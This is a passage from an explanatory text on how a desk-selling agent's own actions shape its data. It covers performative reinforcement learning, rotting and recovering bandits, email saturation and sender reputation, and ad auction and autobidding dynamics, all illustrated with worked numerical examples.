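If the agent never offers a discount, it sells 8 desks a week at $400. If it discounts every fourth week, it sells 5, 8 and 8 desks in the full-price weeks, an average of 7. If it discounts every other week, the average is 5. Demand at $400 seems to fall as the agent discounts more, though customers follow the same rule throughout. The apparent change disappears once the agent includes last week's price in the state.

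The same method works for any environment that depends on its history. Let h_t be the record of everything the agent has observed and done up to week t. The probability of the next observation o_{t+1} after action a_t is P_t(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t), where the function P_t may differ from week to week. If we treat the whole record h_t as the state, we can tell the week from its length, so we can combine P_1, P_2 and so on into a single function of state and action. The next state is the old record plus the latest action and observation, so this function also gives the probability of each next state. The decision process is therefore stationary, meaning that the same state and action always give the same probabilities.

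Holidays and new rivals fit this description too, because the function can give different chances for different dates and past events. Even facts the agent can't see, such as what customers tell each other, only make the next observation less certain. So whether the world has changed depends on how we describe it. Wibowo and colleagues' obstacles, for example, switch from moving one square to moving two. The rule has changed if the state consists only of positions, but the switch is just another change of state if the state also includes which rule is in force. Wibowo and colleagues recognize a version of this for several learning agents, where the classification depends on whether we describe the situation from one agent's perspective or for all of them jointly.

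The argument assumes that customers respond to what the agent does and not directly to its policy. Suppose an employee posts the two-day basket rule online. Customers who have never dealt with the agent now respond to the rule, even in situations where the agent has not yet used it. Customers would behave differently toward two agents with identical records but different leaked rules. The state has to include the policy for the description to be stationary again.

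### Why a bigger state is not enough

If the state contains the whole history, no state ever occurs twice, so the agent can learn only by treating different histories as alike. With three possible prices and ten possible sales levels each week, there are about 590 trillion possible records after ten weeks, and the agent will see only one of them. But once it groups histories together, the environment can again appear to change.

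Smaller additions to the state also reduce the data available for each state. A year of weekly sales at three price levels gives about 17 weeks per level. Adding last week's price makes nine combinations with about six weeks each, and adding the week before that leaves about two weeks each. Some combinations may have no data. An agent that discounts every other week never sees a full-price week that follows another, so it can't learn that such a week would sell 8 desks.

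A stationary description also doesn't help with an event that happens only once. The complete table of probabilities may include an entry for a new tariff, but the agent has no earlier tariff to learn that entry from.

Missing information can also hide a real change. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the side correctly. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera image is mirrored, so the agent still sees "left" 70% of the time. It can discover the change only by moving, because its movements now appear reversed.

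The desk agent's own past actions are the easiest information to add to its state, because it already knows its earlier prices, bids and messages and only has to keep them. This record can't explain every change in its sales, but it stops the agent from mistaking a customer's response to remembering its last discount for a change in the market.

### Rules that depend on the policy

The agent can rarely track every customer's memory. *Performative reinforcement learning* leaves out such details and lets the environment's rules depend directly on the policy. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) write P_π for the probabilities of moving between states when the agent deploys policy π, and r_π for the rewards. Let V(π, π′) be the expected total reward of following π in the environment that π′ produces, where a reward k steps ahead counts for γ^k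 of its value. Here γ is a discount factor below 1, not the curvature of the previous section.

The definitions of stability and optimality carry over from models to policies. A stable policy π_S maximizes V(π, π_S) over all policies π, and an optimal policy maximizes V(π, π). *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) contrasts this setting with most earlier work on non-stationary reinforcement learning, which assumes that the environment changes by a limited amount and independently of the policy.

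Mandal and colleagues show with a small example that stable and optimal policies can differ even when there is only one state. In a version for the desk agent, each email is either a sales offer or a useful guide to choosing a desk. If a share θ of the emails are guides, an offer earns 50 + 20θ cents, because readers trust the shop more, and a guide earns 50 − 20θ cents. The optimal policy is to send one guide in every four emails. Offers then earn 55 cents and guides earn 45, for an average of 52.5 cents. Because offers earn 10 cents more in these data, retraining makes the agent drop the guides, and the average falls to 50 cents. This offers-only policy is stable, because an offer and a guide would now each earn 50 cents and retraining does not bring the guides back.

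### Why the set of possible plans moves

With several states, the policy affects which states occur as well as what they pay. Mandal and colleagues describe a plan by its *occupancy measure* d(s, a), the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. A plan is feasible only if the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the arrivals from other states:

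Σ_a d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} d(s′, a) P(s | s′, a),

where ρ(s) is the chance of starting in s. The total reward is then the sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions.

In the price example of the previous section, the agent chose from the same range of prices at every retraining. Here the condition on d contains P, which depends on the deployed policy. Suppose the agent emails an offer to every regular customer each week. At first, 90% of the attentive customers stay attentive from one week to the next, and half of the inattentive ones become attentive again. In the long run, 83% of the offers reach attentive customers. If the weekly offers then annoy people, so that only 70% stay attentive, this share falls to 62.5%, and a plan in which 83% of weekly offers reach attentive customers is no longer feasible. Because the feasible set changes with the deployed policy, the convergence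 proof for performative prediction doesn't carry over directly. Mandal and colleagues instead work with the dual, a mathematically equivalent problem whose feasible set doesn't change.

Since the total reward is linear in d, a tiny change in the data can also make the best plan jump from one extreme to another, like the ad budget that switched between two keywords. Mandal and colleagues prevent this by subtracting a penalty of (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)², which discourages plans that concentrate on a few states and actions. Let ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly rewards and transitions respond to a change in d, and let S be the number of states. If these sensitivities are finite, a stable plan exists. Retraining is certain to reach it if

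λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

This requirement is very strong. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.01, λ must exceed about 2 million. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would far outweigh the reward and the agent would mostly spread out its actions.

In Mandal and colleagues' simulations, retraining could converge with much weaker penalties. One agent steered an actor across a grid, while other agents could override its moves and adjusted to its policy. With a penalty of λ = 1, retraining converged when the other agents responded smoothly, but not when they responded very sharply. In a second set of runs with a smoother response, it converged only if λ was large enough.

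When the agent learns from records instead of knowing the new rules, it sees the changed environment only through the actions it takes there. The theory then also requires the deployed policy to sometimes try whatever the next policy will rely on. An agent that has stopped sending guides can't tell from its new records what a guide would earn. Mandal and Radanović extended the theory to environments with very many states that a smaller number of features can describe. Their theorem also requires that transitions not respond too strongly to the policy, and a larger penalty does not remove that limit.

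### Customers who adjust slowly

In the settings discussed so far, the environment responds to each policy immediately and fully. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) describes an environment whose current rules depend on both the current policy and the previous rules. This is also a practical use of the missing-state argument, because the changing environment follows one fixed law if the previous rules are treated as the state and the choice of policy as the action.

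The agent can retrain every round, or it can keep each policy for k rounds and retrain only on data from the last round, which Rank and colleagues call *delayed repeated retraining*. In a version of the first price example from the previous section, demand moves only a quarter of the way each week toward its settled level of 10 − 0.4p. The agent raises its price from $200 to $460. If it then retrains weekly, it charges $447, $438 and $432. If it waits three weeks and retrains once, it charges $430. Both final prices are about equally close to the stable price of $417, but waiting takes one retraining instead of three. Rank and colleagues' theory has a similar tradeoff, since delay reduces the number of retrainings but may increase the total number of rounds.

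Waiting longer between retrainings can also do harm when customers respond strongly. In the second price example, demand settled at 10 − 2.5p and each retraining overshot by more than the last. If demand moves only a quarter of the way to its settled level each week, weekly retraining converges, because the agent corrects its price before customers have fully reacted. Retraining every seven weeks still converges, but the swings grow again if the agent waits eight weeks or more.

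Delayed retraining discards the data from all but the last round. Rank and colleagues' *mixed* version keeps some data from every round, with more from recent ones. With three rounds and a growth factor of 2, it could use 100 records from the first round, 200 from the second and 400 from the third. When customers change slowly, older records remain informative and the factor can be close to 1. At a factor of 1.1, the last of the three rounds has to supply only 37% of the records.

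In a similar grid simulation, the mixed method settled faster than both alternatives, whether the environment adjusted quickly or slowly. It retrained only every third round but used more data each time. Rank and colleagues measured how quickly each method approached its own final policy, not how much that policy earned. The runs lasted about 12,000 deployments. A shop could not carry out nearly that many, so the first few dozen would matter most to it.

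### Looking for the optimal policy

All of these methods aim at a stable policy. In the email example, they would lead the agent to drop its guides. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first method that provably reaches an optimal policy in a number of trials that grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. The method changes the policy slightly in a random direction, deploys it, and measures the reward it earns in the resulting environment, then does the same in the opposite direction. It averages the difference between the two rewards over many directions to determine how to adjust the policy.

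Suppose guides make up 10% of the desk agent's emails. It tries 5% and earns 50.9 cents per email, then tries 15% and earns 52.1 cents, so it should send more guides. But offers earned more than guides in both trials, so retraining on the data from either one would have led the agent to send no guides.

As with prices, a search in small steps can miss the best policy. Chen and Huang add a penalty to the score to discourage policies that are too predictable. They prove that the search cannot miss the best policy for this combined score if the penalty is strong enough relative to the environment's response and every policy visits every state often enough. The policy it finds may earn less reward than the one that maximizes reward alone. In their simulation, the method beat retraining whether or not the score included the penalty.

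The main obstacle for a shop is the number of trials needed. In Chen and Huang's bound, halving the error takes about 16 times as many trials. The email example has only one number to adjust, but a policy with 100 states and three actions in each has 200 numbers to adjust. Each trial also has to last until customers have adjusted to the policy, which can take months.

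## Exhausted lead lists and tired audiences

Each email the desk agent sends uses up or tires its audience a little, and the resulting fall in response is called *saturation*. The remedy is to add new names if the list is used up, or to pause the emails if the audience is tired. Replies can also fall because mail providers have stopped trusting the sender or because fewer offices want desks, and the agent's dashboard shows the same decline in all four cases.

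### A list that gets worse although no lead has changed

Suppose the agent has 10,000 leads. Of these, 1,000 reply to an email 10% of the time, 3,000 reply 4% of the time and 6,000 reply 1% of the time. The agent ranks them correctly and emails 500 a day, best first. It gets 50 replies a day for two days, 20 a day for the next six and 5 a day for the last twelve. Daily replies fall by 90%, even though no lead has become less likely to reply. If the agent emailed the same list in random order, it would get a steady reply rate of 2.8%, or about 14 replies a day.

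Both orders bring in 280 replies over the 20 days. Best first brings in 220 of them in the first eight days, compared with 112 in random order, so it is usually the better choice. But the agent could misread the results. After two days, it could forecast 1,000 replies from the whole list. If it also changed its subject line on the third day, just as replies fell from 50 to 20 a day, it might blame the new subject line for the drop.

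The agent can avoid this mistake by comparing each day's replies with the number it expected from those particular leads. If it predicted a 4% reply rate for 500 leads, 20 replies match the prediction. This check relies on accurate predictions, so the agent could also set aside 1,000 leads at random and email 50 of them a day. Their reply rate doesn't depend on the order of the main list. But they would send only 1.4 replies a day on average, so the agent might need weeks to notice even that their reply rate had halved.

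### What each cause predicts

Three groups of leads help separate the causes. Fresh leads come from a new list that the agent gathered in the same way as the old one. Rested leads have received emails before, but none for several weeks. Untouched leads are on the old list and have never received an email.

| Cause of the fall | Fresh leads | Rested leads | Untouched leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best leads used first | The best of them reply at the old high rate | Reply no better than without the rest | Reply rarely, as they would have at the start |
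| Same people contacted too often | Reply normally | Reply better than before the rest | Reply normally for their type |
| Sender's reputation fell | Reply less to email | Reply less to email, even after the rest | Reply less to email |
| Demand fell everywhere | Reply less | Reply less until demand returns | Reply less |

The last two causes look alike in the table, but the agent can tell them apart by phoning leads. If its emails are going to spam folders, leads should respond normally to calls. If offices have stopped buying desks, calls will do badly too.

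Reply rates may change during a rest because a holiday ends or a sale begins, so the agent has to compare rested leads with similar leads that it kept emailing over the same weeks. It should also expect a second email to do worse than the first even if nobody is tired. Suppose the 1,000 best leads are 200 keen ones who reply 40% of the time and 800 others who reply 2.5% of the time. The first email gets 100 replies, 80 of them from keen leads. If the agent writes again to the 900 who didn't reply, only 120 of them are keen, and the reply rate drops from 10% to 7.5%. A third email to those who still haven't replied would get 5.7%. A rest would not raise these rates, because many of the keen leads have already replied.

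### Rested and restless bandits

Mathematicians study such choices as *multi-armed bandit* problems, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or *arms*, and sees the reward only for the one it picks. For the desk agent, an arm could be a group of leads, such as law firms or schools, and the reward could be the reply rate for a batch of emails.

Let μ_i(t, n) be the expected reward of arm i at time t, after the agent has used it n times. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) defines an arm as *rested* if its reward depends only on n, and *restless* if its reward depends only on t. Rested arms formalize self-caused shifts, and restless arms formalize outside shifts. The list of 10,000 leads, treated as one arm and emailed best first, is rested because its reply rate drops after two batches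 and again after eight, whether the agent sends a batch every day or every month.

The match is imperfect because one arm can affect another. If law firms report the agent's emails as spam, its emails to schools may also go to spam. The reply rate from schools then falls, although the agent has not emailed any schools in the meantime. In the agent's records, schools look like a restless arm, even though the agent caused the change.

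### Audiences that recover

The simplest model of decline is a *rotting* bandit, in which rewards can only fall. This suits a list that the agent is using up. People who are tired of emails may become interested again, so they suit a *recovering* bandit, where the reward depends on the time since the agent last used the arm. *NeurWIN* (2021) gives the example of someone who has just bought a television and ignores television ads for a while. In *Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2021), the reward drops as soon as the agent uses an arm and climbs back while the arm is idle.

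Researchers disagree on whether to call such an arm "rested". *State-Separated SARSA* (2024) does, because the arm's reward depends on how the agent has used it, whereas *Recovering Bandits* (2019) reserves the word for arms that change only when played. The agent causes the change under either definition, since the arm would have had nothing to recover from if the agent had never played it.

Because audiences recover between emails, always emailing the group with the highest current reply rate can lower the average rate over time. Suppose the agent can email one group a week. Schools always reply at 3.5%. Law firms reply at 3% if they were last emailed one week ago, 4% after two weeks and 8% after three or more. An agent that always picks the higher current rate will alternate between the two groups and average 3.75%. If it instead emails schools for two weeks before each email to law firms,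 it averages 5%. The agent can find this plan by looking two weeks ahead, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of weeks, reaching 10 billion for ten groups over ten weeks.

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) uses a linear dynamical system, in which satiation builds up with use and fades in between. A simple version without randomness is

s_{t+1} = γ(s_t + u_t), reply rate = b − λs_t,

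where s_t is the satiation level in week t and u_t is 1 if the agent sends an email that week and 0 otherwise. The share of satiation that remains after a week is γ, the reply rate of a fully rested audience is b, and λ is the loss in reply rate per unit of satiation. Suppose b is 6%, λ is 2 percentage points and γ is one half. If the agent emails every week, the reply rate goes from 6% to 5%, 4.5% and 4.25%, and settles at 4%. If it emails every other week, the rate settles at about 5.3%.

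With 1,000 people on the list, weekly emails bring in 80 replies every two weeks, and fortnightly emails bring in 53. The second email adds only 27 replies, a rate of 2.7%, but the dashboard shows the average for both emails, which is 4%. If an email needs a reply rate of at least 3% to be worth sending, weekly emails look profitable, but the agent would do better to send half as many.

### Choosing well without knowing the cause

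Seznec and colleagues found an algorithm that handles either kind of decline without being told which kind it faces. They call it RAW-UCB, for Rotting Adaptive Window Upper Confidence Bound. At each step t, it gives every arm a score and picks the arm with the highest score:

score_i = min_h [average of the last h rewards from arm i + σ√(2α log t / h)].

The second term is an allowance for bad luck, where σ measures how noisy the rewards are and α sets how cautious the agent is. The allowance is smaller for longer windows h because averaging more rewards reduces the noise. But a longer window also includes older rewards, which may overstate the current value of a declining arm.

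Suppose the last four batches to law firms got 10%, 10%, 4% and 4%, in that order, and the allowance for one batch is 3 points. The latest batch alone gives 4% + 3% = 7%. The last two give about 6.1%, the last three 7.7% and all four 8.5%. The score for law firms is the lowest of these, 6.1%. Schools got 5% in each of four batches and score 6.5%, so the agent emails schools next.

The agent can safely use the lowest figure because rewards never rise. Any average of past rewards, plus a large enough allowance for luck, is therefore an upper limit on the next reward, and the lowest such limit is the most informative. This holds whether the agent's own emails or the passage of time caused the decline, so the agent can choose the next group without knowing the cause.

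The guarantee concerns *regret*, which here means the gap between the agent's total reward and that of the best plan made with full knowledge of how every arm will change. (The regret in the section on predictions used a weaker comparison, with the best fixed choice.) For K rested arms and T rounds, the expected regret is at most

Cσ√(log T) · (√(KT) + K) + 6KL,

where C is a constant that depends on α, and L limits both how far a reward can drop between one use and the next and how far apart the arms start. The total grows roughly with √T, so four times as many rounds about halve the loss per round. For restless arms that stay level except for occasional drops, √(KT) becomes √(ΥKT), where Υ is the number of level periods. In both cases no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

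Seznec and colleagues tested the method on real click records from Yahoo's front page, covering evenings and nights, when readers' interest in the news declined. With a tuned α, it consistently outperformed an older method that keeps trying arms at random. Their test with rested arms used simulated data.

The guarantee no longer holds if reply rates can recover. After a bad holiday week, the low reply rate stays in the agent's records and keeps the score for law firms down, so the agent may avoid them long after they have returned to work. Algorithms for rewards that can rise have to keep checking neglected arms or discard old data.

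### When some options wear out and others expire

Seznec and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do well in every case when rested and restless arms occur together. Suppose the desk agent has 20 weeks and sends 100 emails a week. Its regular list gets 6 replies a week but might stop producing replies after ten weeks of use. A list of people who visited a trade fair gets 4 replies a week for the first ten weeks, then none because the visitors have bought desks elsewhere.

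If the regular list won't run dry, the best plan is to use it throughout, for 120 replies. If it will, the best plan is to email the fair visitors for ten weeks and save the regular list for the last ten, for 100 replies. An agent that always uses whichever list is currently better would get only 60 in that case, because neither list would produce replies by week 11. But the agent can't find out whether the regular list will run dry without using it for ten weeks, and by then the fair visitors will no longer reply.

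The agent can hedge by emailing the fair visitors for seven of the first ten weeks, which loses 14 replies if the regular list lasts and 12 if it runs out. In Seznec and colleagues' version, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no noise, any learning agent can lose at least about T/8 over T rounds in some cases, so its loss per round doesn't shrink however long it runs. A seller who knows roughly how many leads are left can do better than this worst case. The cause of a decline matters here, though it didn't for RAW-UCB, because an agent can save a list for later if it declines only with use, but not if it declines with time.

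### A field test with catalogs

Companies had to decide how often to contact customers long before email. Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, worked with a women's clothing company that had records of 1.73 million customers. They described each customer with 13 variables, including how much the customer had bought and how many catalogs had arrived recently, with each catalog counting for less as the weeks passed. They grouped customers with similar histories and used the records to estimate how each group behaved with and without a catalog. They then used these estimates to calculate a mailing policy that would maximize long-run profit.

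Their calculations suggest that more contact can also increase later sales. When future profits were discounted at 15% a month, the best policy mailed catalogs to 21% of active customers on an average mailing date. At 0.87% a month, which gives future profits much more weight, it mailed to 76%. The company itself mailed to 59%. An agent that judges every message by immediate replies would miss these delayed benefits.

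Simester and colleagues then ran a six-month test with 12 mailing dates on 60,000 customers who had bought something in the previous three years. They divided the customers into three groups by expected value and, within each group, randomly assigned them to receive catalogs under the new policy or the company's old one.

The new policy sent more catalogs to the least valuable customers. Profit from them during the test was 96% lower than under the old policy, against a predicted drop of 56%, but they ended the test with purchase histories associated with higher future profit. Counting both profit during the test and estimated future profit, the policy gained 7%, against a predicted 11%. For the middle group it gained 10%, against a predicted 5%. These gains depend on the model's own estimates of future profit, since the researchers had no sales data from after the test.

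The policy failed with the most valuable customers. The model predicted that sending them fewer catalogs would raise total profit, including estimated future profit, by 3%. Instead, that total fell by 16%, and profit during the test fell by 26%. The company had mailed these customers more than 85% of the time, so its records held few cases in which they received nothing. Nearly all of those cases came from nine of the 108 mailing dates, so the effect of anything unusual about those dates could be mistaken for an effect of not mailing. The gap narrowed as the test went on. In the last four weeks, the new policy mailed these customers 20% fewer catalogs and earned 2% more gross profit before mailing costs. These customers may have been getting too many catalogs before, although four weeks is a short period to judge from.

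The desk agent would have the same problem if it emailed its best leads every Monday. Simester and colleagues concluded that the company would first have to vary its mailings to its best customers at random. The alternative is to assume a model of how customers decide, as Füsun Gönül and Mengze Shi did in a 1998 study that Simester and colleagues discuss. Such a model can predict the effect of mailings the company has never tried, but if its assumed form is wrong, the errors may be largest where there are few data to reveal them.

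### Tired of the message or tired of the sender

Duolingo, the language-learning app, sends its users daily reminders to practice, which it used to pick at random from a set of prewritten messages. *hi its duo the ai behind the meme* describes how the company analyzed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. Some learners will practice whatever message they get, so Duolingo compared each message only with others sent to the same type of learner. Messages worked especially well the first time a learner saw them, and the effect wore off with repetition.

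A standard bandit algorithm would find the best message and keep sending it. Duolingo's version lowers the score of any message the learner has seen recently, then lets the score recover over time, following the same forgetting curve the app uses to model how people remember words. When Duolingo tested the algorithm on real users, more learners completed lessons within weeks.

This is evidence that people tire of a particular message, but it doesn't show how many reminders they will tolerate. New wording from the desk agent may help with leads who have read the same offer three times, but not with those who want fewer emails from the shop.

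People who tire of a sender can also leave for good. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, in *Is now a good time?*, studied when Twitter should send notifications to people's phones, since users who get too many may turn them off. They used reinforcement learning to account for each notification's later effects, and in an experiment on Twitter this kept more people using the service. In a recovering bandit, the sender can make up for too many messages by waiting, but waiting does not bring back someone who has turned off notifications or unsubscribed.

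### When mail stops reaching the inbox

Mail providers count how often people mark a sender's messages as spam. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* advises senders to keep this rate, which Google calculates daily, below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Bulk senders' messages are less likely to reach the inbox when the rate is above 0.1%, and even less likely at 0.3% or more. Bulk senders above 0.3% also can't get Google's help with delivery problems until they have stayed below that level for seven days in a row. In November 2025 Google began to enforce its requirements more strictly, including by temporarily or permanently rejecting messages that don't meet them.

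These limits are tight for a small sender. If the desk agent sends 500 emails a day to personal Gmail accounts, one complaint is 0.2% and two are 0.4%. The published rules don't cover mail to Google Workspace accounts, which many offices use, so the agent may have less information about how its business leads' mail systems treat its emails. Yahoo's *FAQs* give no figure and state only that Yahoo evaluates mail continuously and may delay mail from domains with many complaints.

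According to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, a high complaint rate can suddenly drop to zero because Gmail now sends most of the messages straight to spam, where recipients no longer report them. Suppose the agent gets 14 replies and two complaints a day, and Gmail then diverts four fifths of its emails. Complaints fall to about two every five days, and replies fall to about three a day. An agent that judges its emails only by complaints would conclude that people now liked them, and would blame the drop in replies on lower demand for desks.

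If replies from Gmail addresses collapse while those from Yahoo addresses hold up, a fall in demand is an unlikely explanation. But other senders can also damage the agent's reputation. Small senders often use an email service that sends for many customers from one internet address, and Google's *Email sender guidelines* warn that any sender who shares an address affects the reputation of all the others. The agent's emails could start going to spam because of another company's campaign. That shift would come from outside the agent, and sending fewer emails would not fix it.

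An agent that responds to falling replies by sending more email can turn a harmless decline into a real problem. To get 50 replies a day from the 6,000 leads that reply at 1%, the desk agent would have to send 5,000 emails a day, ten times its earlier volume. It would have only 1,000 leads left for the second day. Google warns that even a sudden doubling of volume can lead to sending limits or a loss of reputation. If the emails went to personal Gmail accounts, Google would also permanently classify the shop as a bulk sender after a single day.

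## Bids that change the auction

An agent that has run out of good leads can buy ads to find new ones. But its bids affect who sees the ads and what advertisers pay for them, so the agent also influences the data it gets from ads.

### How a search ad gets its price

When someone searches for "office desk", the search engine holds an auction among the advertisers who chose that keyword. Each advertiser has bid the most it will pay for a click. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes the steps at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The engine estimates each ad's chance of getting a click and multiplies it by the bid to get a score. The ads with the highest scores appear if they clear a minimum called the *reserve*. Under the *generalized second-price* rule, an advertiser pays only if someone clicks, and it pays the smallest bid that would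 have kept its position.

Suppose the desk agent bids $3 and its ad has a 4% chance of a click, for a score of 12 cents. The next advertiser bids $2 and has a 3% chance, for a score of 6 cents. The agent could have matched that score with a bid of $1.50, so a click costs it $1.50. If that advertiser had bid $2.80, the agent would have paid $2.10 for the click.

The agent's own bid does not affect this price, but a higher bid can still raise its average cost. Suppose a bid of $2 wins 100 clicks at an average of $1.50. A bid of $3 wins the same clicks at the same prices, plus 100 more that cost $2.70 on average. The average cost rises to $2.10, as it did in the agent's bad week, although no rival has changed its bid. Under a *first-price* rule, where winners pay what they bid, the higher bid would have raised the cost of every click.

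### How an automated bidder works

Many advertisers leave the bidding to an automated bidder, or *autobidder*, and give it only a budget or a target. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, divide its work into three tasks. It predicts what each click is worth, forecasts how many clicks each bid would win and at what price, and then chooses bids that meet the target. It usually sets them all with a single multiplier α:

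bid = α × predicted value.

If a click from an office manager is worth $4 and one from a student is worth $1, a multiplier of 0.75 gives a bid of $3 for the manager's click and $0.75 for the student's.

*Budget pacing* adjusts the multiplier so that the budget lasts. *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (Yang, Zuo and Kim, 2026) describes a bidder that forecasts its spending for the rest of the day at each multiplier. It finds the multiplier that would use up the remaining budget and the one that would just meet the advertiser's limit on cost per sale. It applies the lower of the two, then recalculates at the next step.

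A limit on average cost can lead a bidder to overpay. Suppose a click is worth $2.10 to the shop, and the bidder must win as many clicks as it can without paying more than $2.10 on average. It will bid $3, because the cheap clicks keep the average within the limit even when others cost more than $2.10. The shop would gain $60 from the 100 clicks won at a lower bid, but it gains nothing from the 200 won at $3.

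### Why a higher bid can make the audience look worse

An *impression* is one display of an ad. Suppose a low bid wins 1,000 impressions, of which 5% lead to a sale. A higher bid wins these and 2,000 more, of which 2% lead to a sale. The agent makes 50 + 40 = 90 sales from 3,000 impressions, so its average conversion rate falls from 5% to 3%. As when the agent advertised the word "cheap", only the mix of viewers has changed. An agent that watches the average would wrongly report that the audience had become worse. To judge the higher bid, it should compare the 40 extra sales with the cost of the 2,000 extra impressions.

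A higher bid can also raise the average conversion rate. If rivals bid most for the viewers most likely to buy, a low bid wins only the viewers they didn't want, while a higher bid also wins some of the likely buyers.

In a second-price auction, an agent that knows the price of each impression can separate the impressions its old bid would have won from those that only its higher bid won. The old bid would have won any impression that cost less than it. If those impressions still convert at 5%, the higher bid explains the fall in the average conversion rate.

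Bottou and colleagues found a related misleading pattern in Bing's records. People clicked on the second ad 7.5% of the time when the top ad had a high predicted click rate and 6.2% of the time when it had a low one, so a popular top ad seemed to help the ad below it. But the pattern reversed once they split the pages by the second ad's own predicted click rate. When that prediction was low, people clicked on the second ad 4.8% of the time below a popular top ad and 5.1% of the time below a less popular one. When it was high, the rates were 15.6% and 18.1%. The likely explanation is that people searching for something to buy click more on every ad. Splitting the data helped here, but analysts can only split by causes they know about and have recorded.

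### What the agent learns from losing

When the agent loses an auction, it often learns only that the price was above its bid. Suppose it bids $1 in 100 auctions and wins 20. It then bids $2 in 100 similar auctions and wins 50, of which 20 cost less than $1. It now has 70 recorded prices, and 40 of them (57%) are below $1. If it used only these prices, it would expect a $1 bid to win 57% of auctions, but such a bid wins 20%.

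Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study early, and *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) describes how to apply their survival models to auctions. These models count each loss as evidence that the price was above the bid. In the example, 160 of the 200 auctions, or 80%, cost more than $1. The agent bid $2 in 80 of those and lost 62.5% of them (50 auctions). The share of all auctions that cost more than $2 is therefore 0.8 × 0.625 = 50%, which is correct.

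If an agent estimates market prices only from the auctions it wins, without correcting for those it loses, its own bids affect the estimate. When it lowers its bids, it wins only the cheaper auctions, and prices seem to have fallen. *Arbitrary Distribution Modeling with Censorship in Real-Time Bidding Advertising* (2021) warns that a price model fitted only to won auctions will predict prices that are too low.

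The agent also tends to win more auctions for viewers whose conversion rate it overestimates. Suppose two groups of viewers both convert at 2%, but the agent predicts 3% for one and 1% for the other. It bids three times as much for the first group, wins mostly there, and gets fewer sales than it forecast. *An Analysis of Selection Bias Issue for Online Advertising* (Suzumura, 2022) studies this kind of bias in an auction that ranks ads by predicted click rate. In an online test, the bias shrank sharply when the model learned from data on all ads.

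### Budgets that run out

A losing bid can change the market too. Suppose 100 clicks are for sale each day, all ads are equally likely to get a click, and the winner pays the next highest bid. A rival bids $3 with a daily budget of $100. If the desk agent bids $1, the rival buys all the clicks at $1 each. If the agent bids $2, it still loses at first, but the rival now pays $2 a click and runs out of money after 50. The agent then buys the other 50 at the next highest bid, 80 cents each.

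In the agent's records, clicks are too expensive in the morning and cheap in the afternoon. Suppose it stops bidding in the morning. Its losing bids had kept afternoon clicks cheap by making the rival spend more before noon. Without them, the rival buys the first 50 clicks at 80 cents each and has $60 left at noon, enough for 30 more at $2. The agent gets 20 clicks in the afternoon instead of 50.

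A bidding agent can't see how much money its rivals have left. *AuctionNet* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024) builds this limit into a simulated market of 48 bidders, based on data from a real advertising platform. Sharing a budget between experimental groups can also bias the results, because one group's bids change how much the other has left to spend.

### When everyone follows good advice

The platform also responds to the agent. A search engine learns from clicks on the ads it shows, so the auctions the agent wins today affect its predicted click rate and therefore its scores in later auctions.

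Some platforms also tell bidders how much less they could have bid and still won. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) shows how this advice can make bids unstable. Suppose two advertisers each bid $8 for short ads that together fill a video break, and a third bids $10 for a long ad that would fill it alone. Either short advertiser could have bid just over $2 and still won, as long as the other stayed at $8. If both take this advice, their bids total just over $4 and they lose. They then raise their bids again, and the cycle repeats. Bids can converge if the platform instead recommends cuts that keep the two short advertisers' combined bids above $10.

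### What small random changes revealed at Bing

Bottou and colleagues used a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to trace what happens on a page of search results. A person's intention leads to a search, which determines which ads can compete. The bids and predicted click rates determine which ads are shown and their prices. The person's intention and the ads shown determine the clicks. Since people don't see the predicted click rates or the prices, these can affect clicks on that page only through the ads shown.

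The graph leaves out slower effects. A page full of poor ads may make someone less likely to click next month, and advertisers change their bids when they're disappointed with the results. Bottou and colleagues set these effects aside by assuming that what happens on one page doesn't affect any other page. They call this the *isolation assumption*.

They then estimated what would have happened with different reserves for the prominent positions above the search results. For each page, they multiplied these reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They collected data on 22 million pages over five weeks. To estimate the clicks per page under another rule for choosing the multiplier, they reweighted these pages:

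estimate = (1/n) Σ yᵢ · p*(mᵢ)/p(mᵢ),

where yᵢ is the number of clicks on page i and mᵢ is its multiplier. The function p gives how likely each multiplier was in the experiment, and p* how likely it would be under the other rule.

The desk agent could do the same with its bids. Suppose it multiplies them by 0.9, 1 or 1.1, each a third of the time, and earns $20, $22 and $21 per 100 auctions. To estimate what it would earn by using 1.1 in 80% of auctions and the other two in 10% each, it weights the results by 0.3, 0.3 and 2.4 and gets $21. It can use the same data to estimate its earnings for any mix of the three multipliers, but not for a multiplier of 1.5, which it never tried. Bottou and colleagues separately report the uncertainty from having too few data and the uncertainty from rarely trying the setting in question. Collecting more pages helps with the first, but the second requires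 wider random changes.

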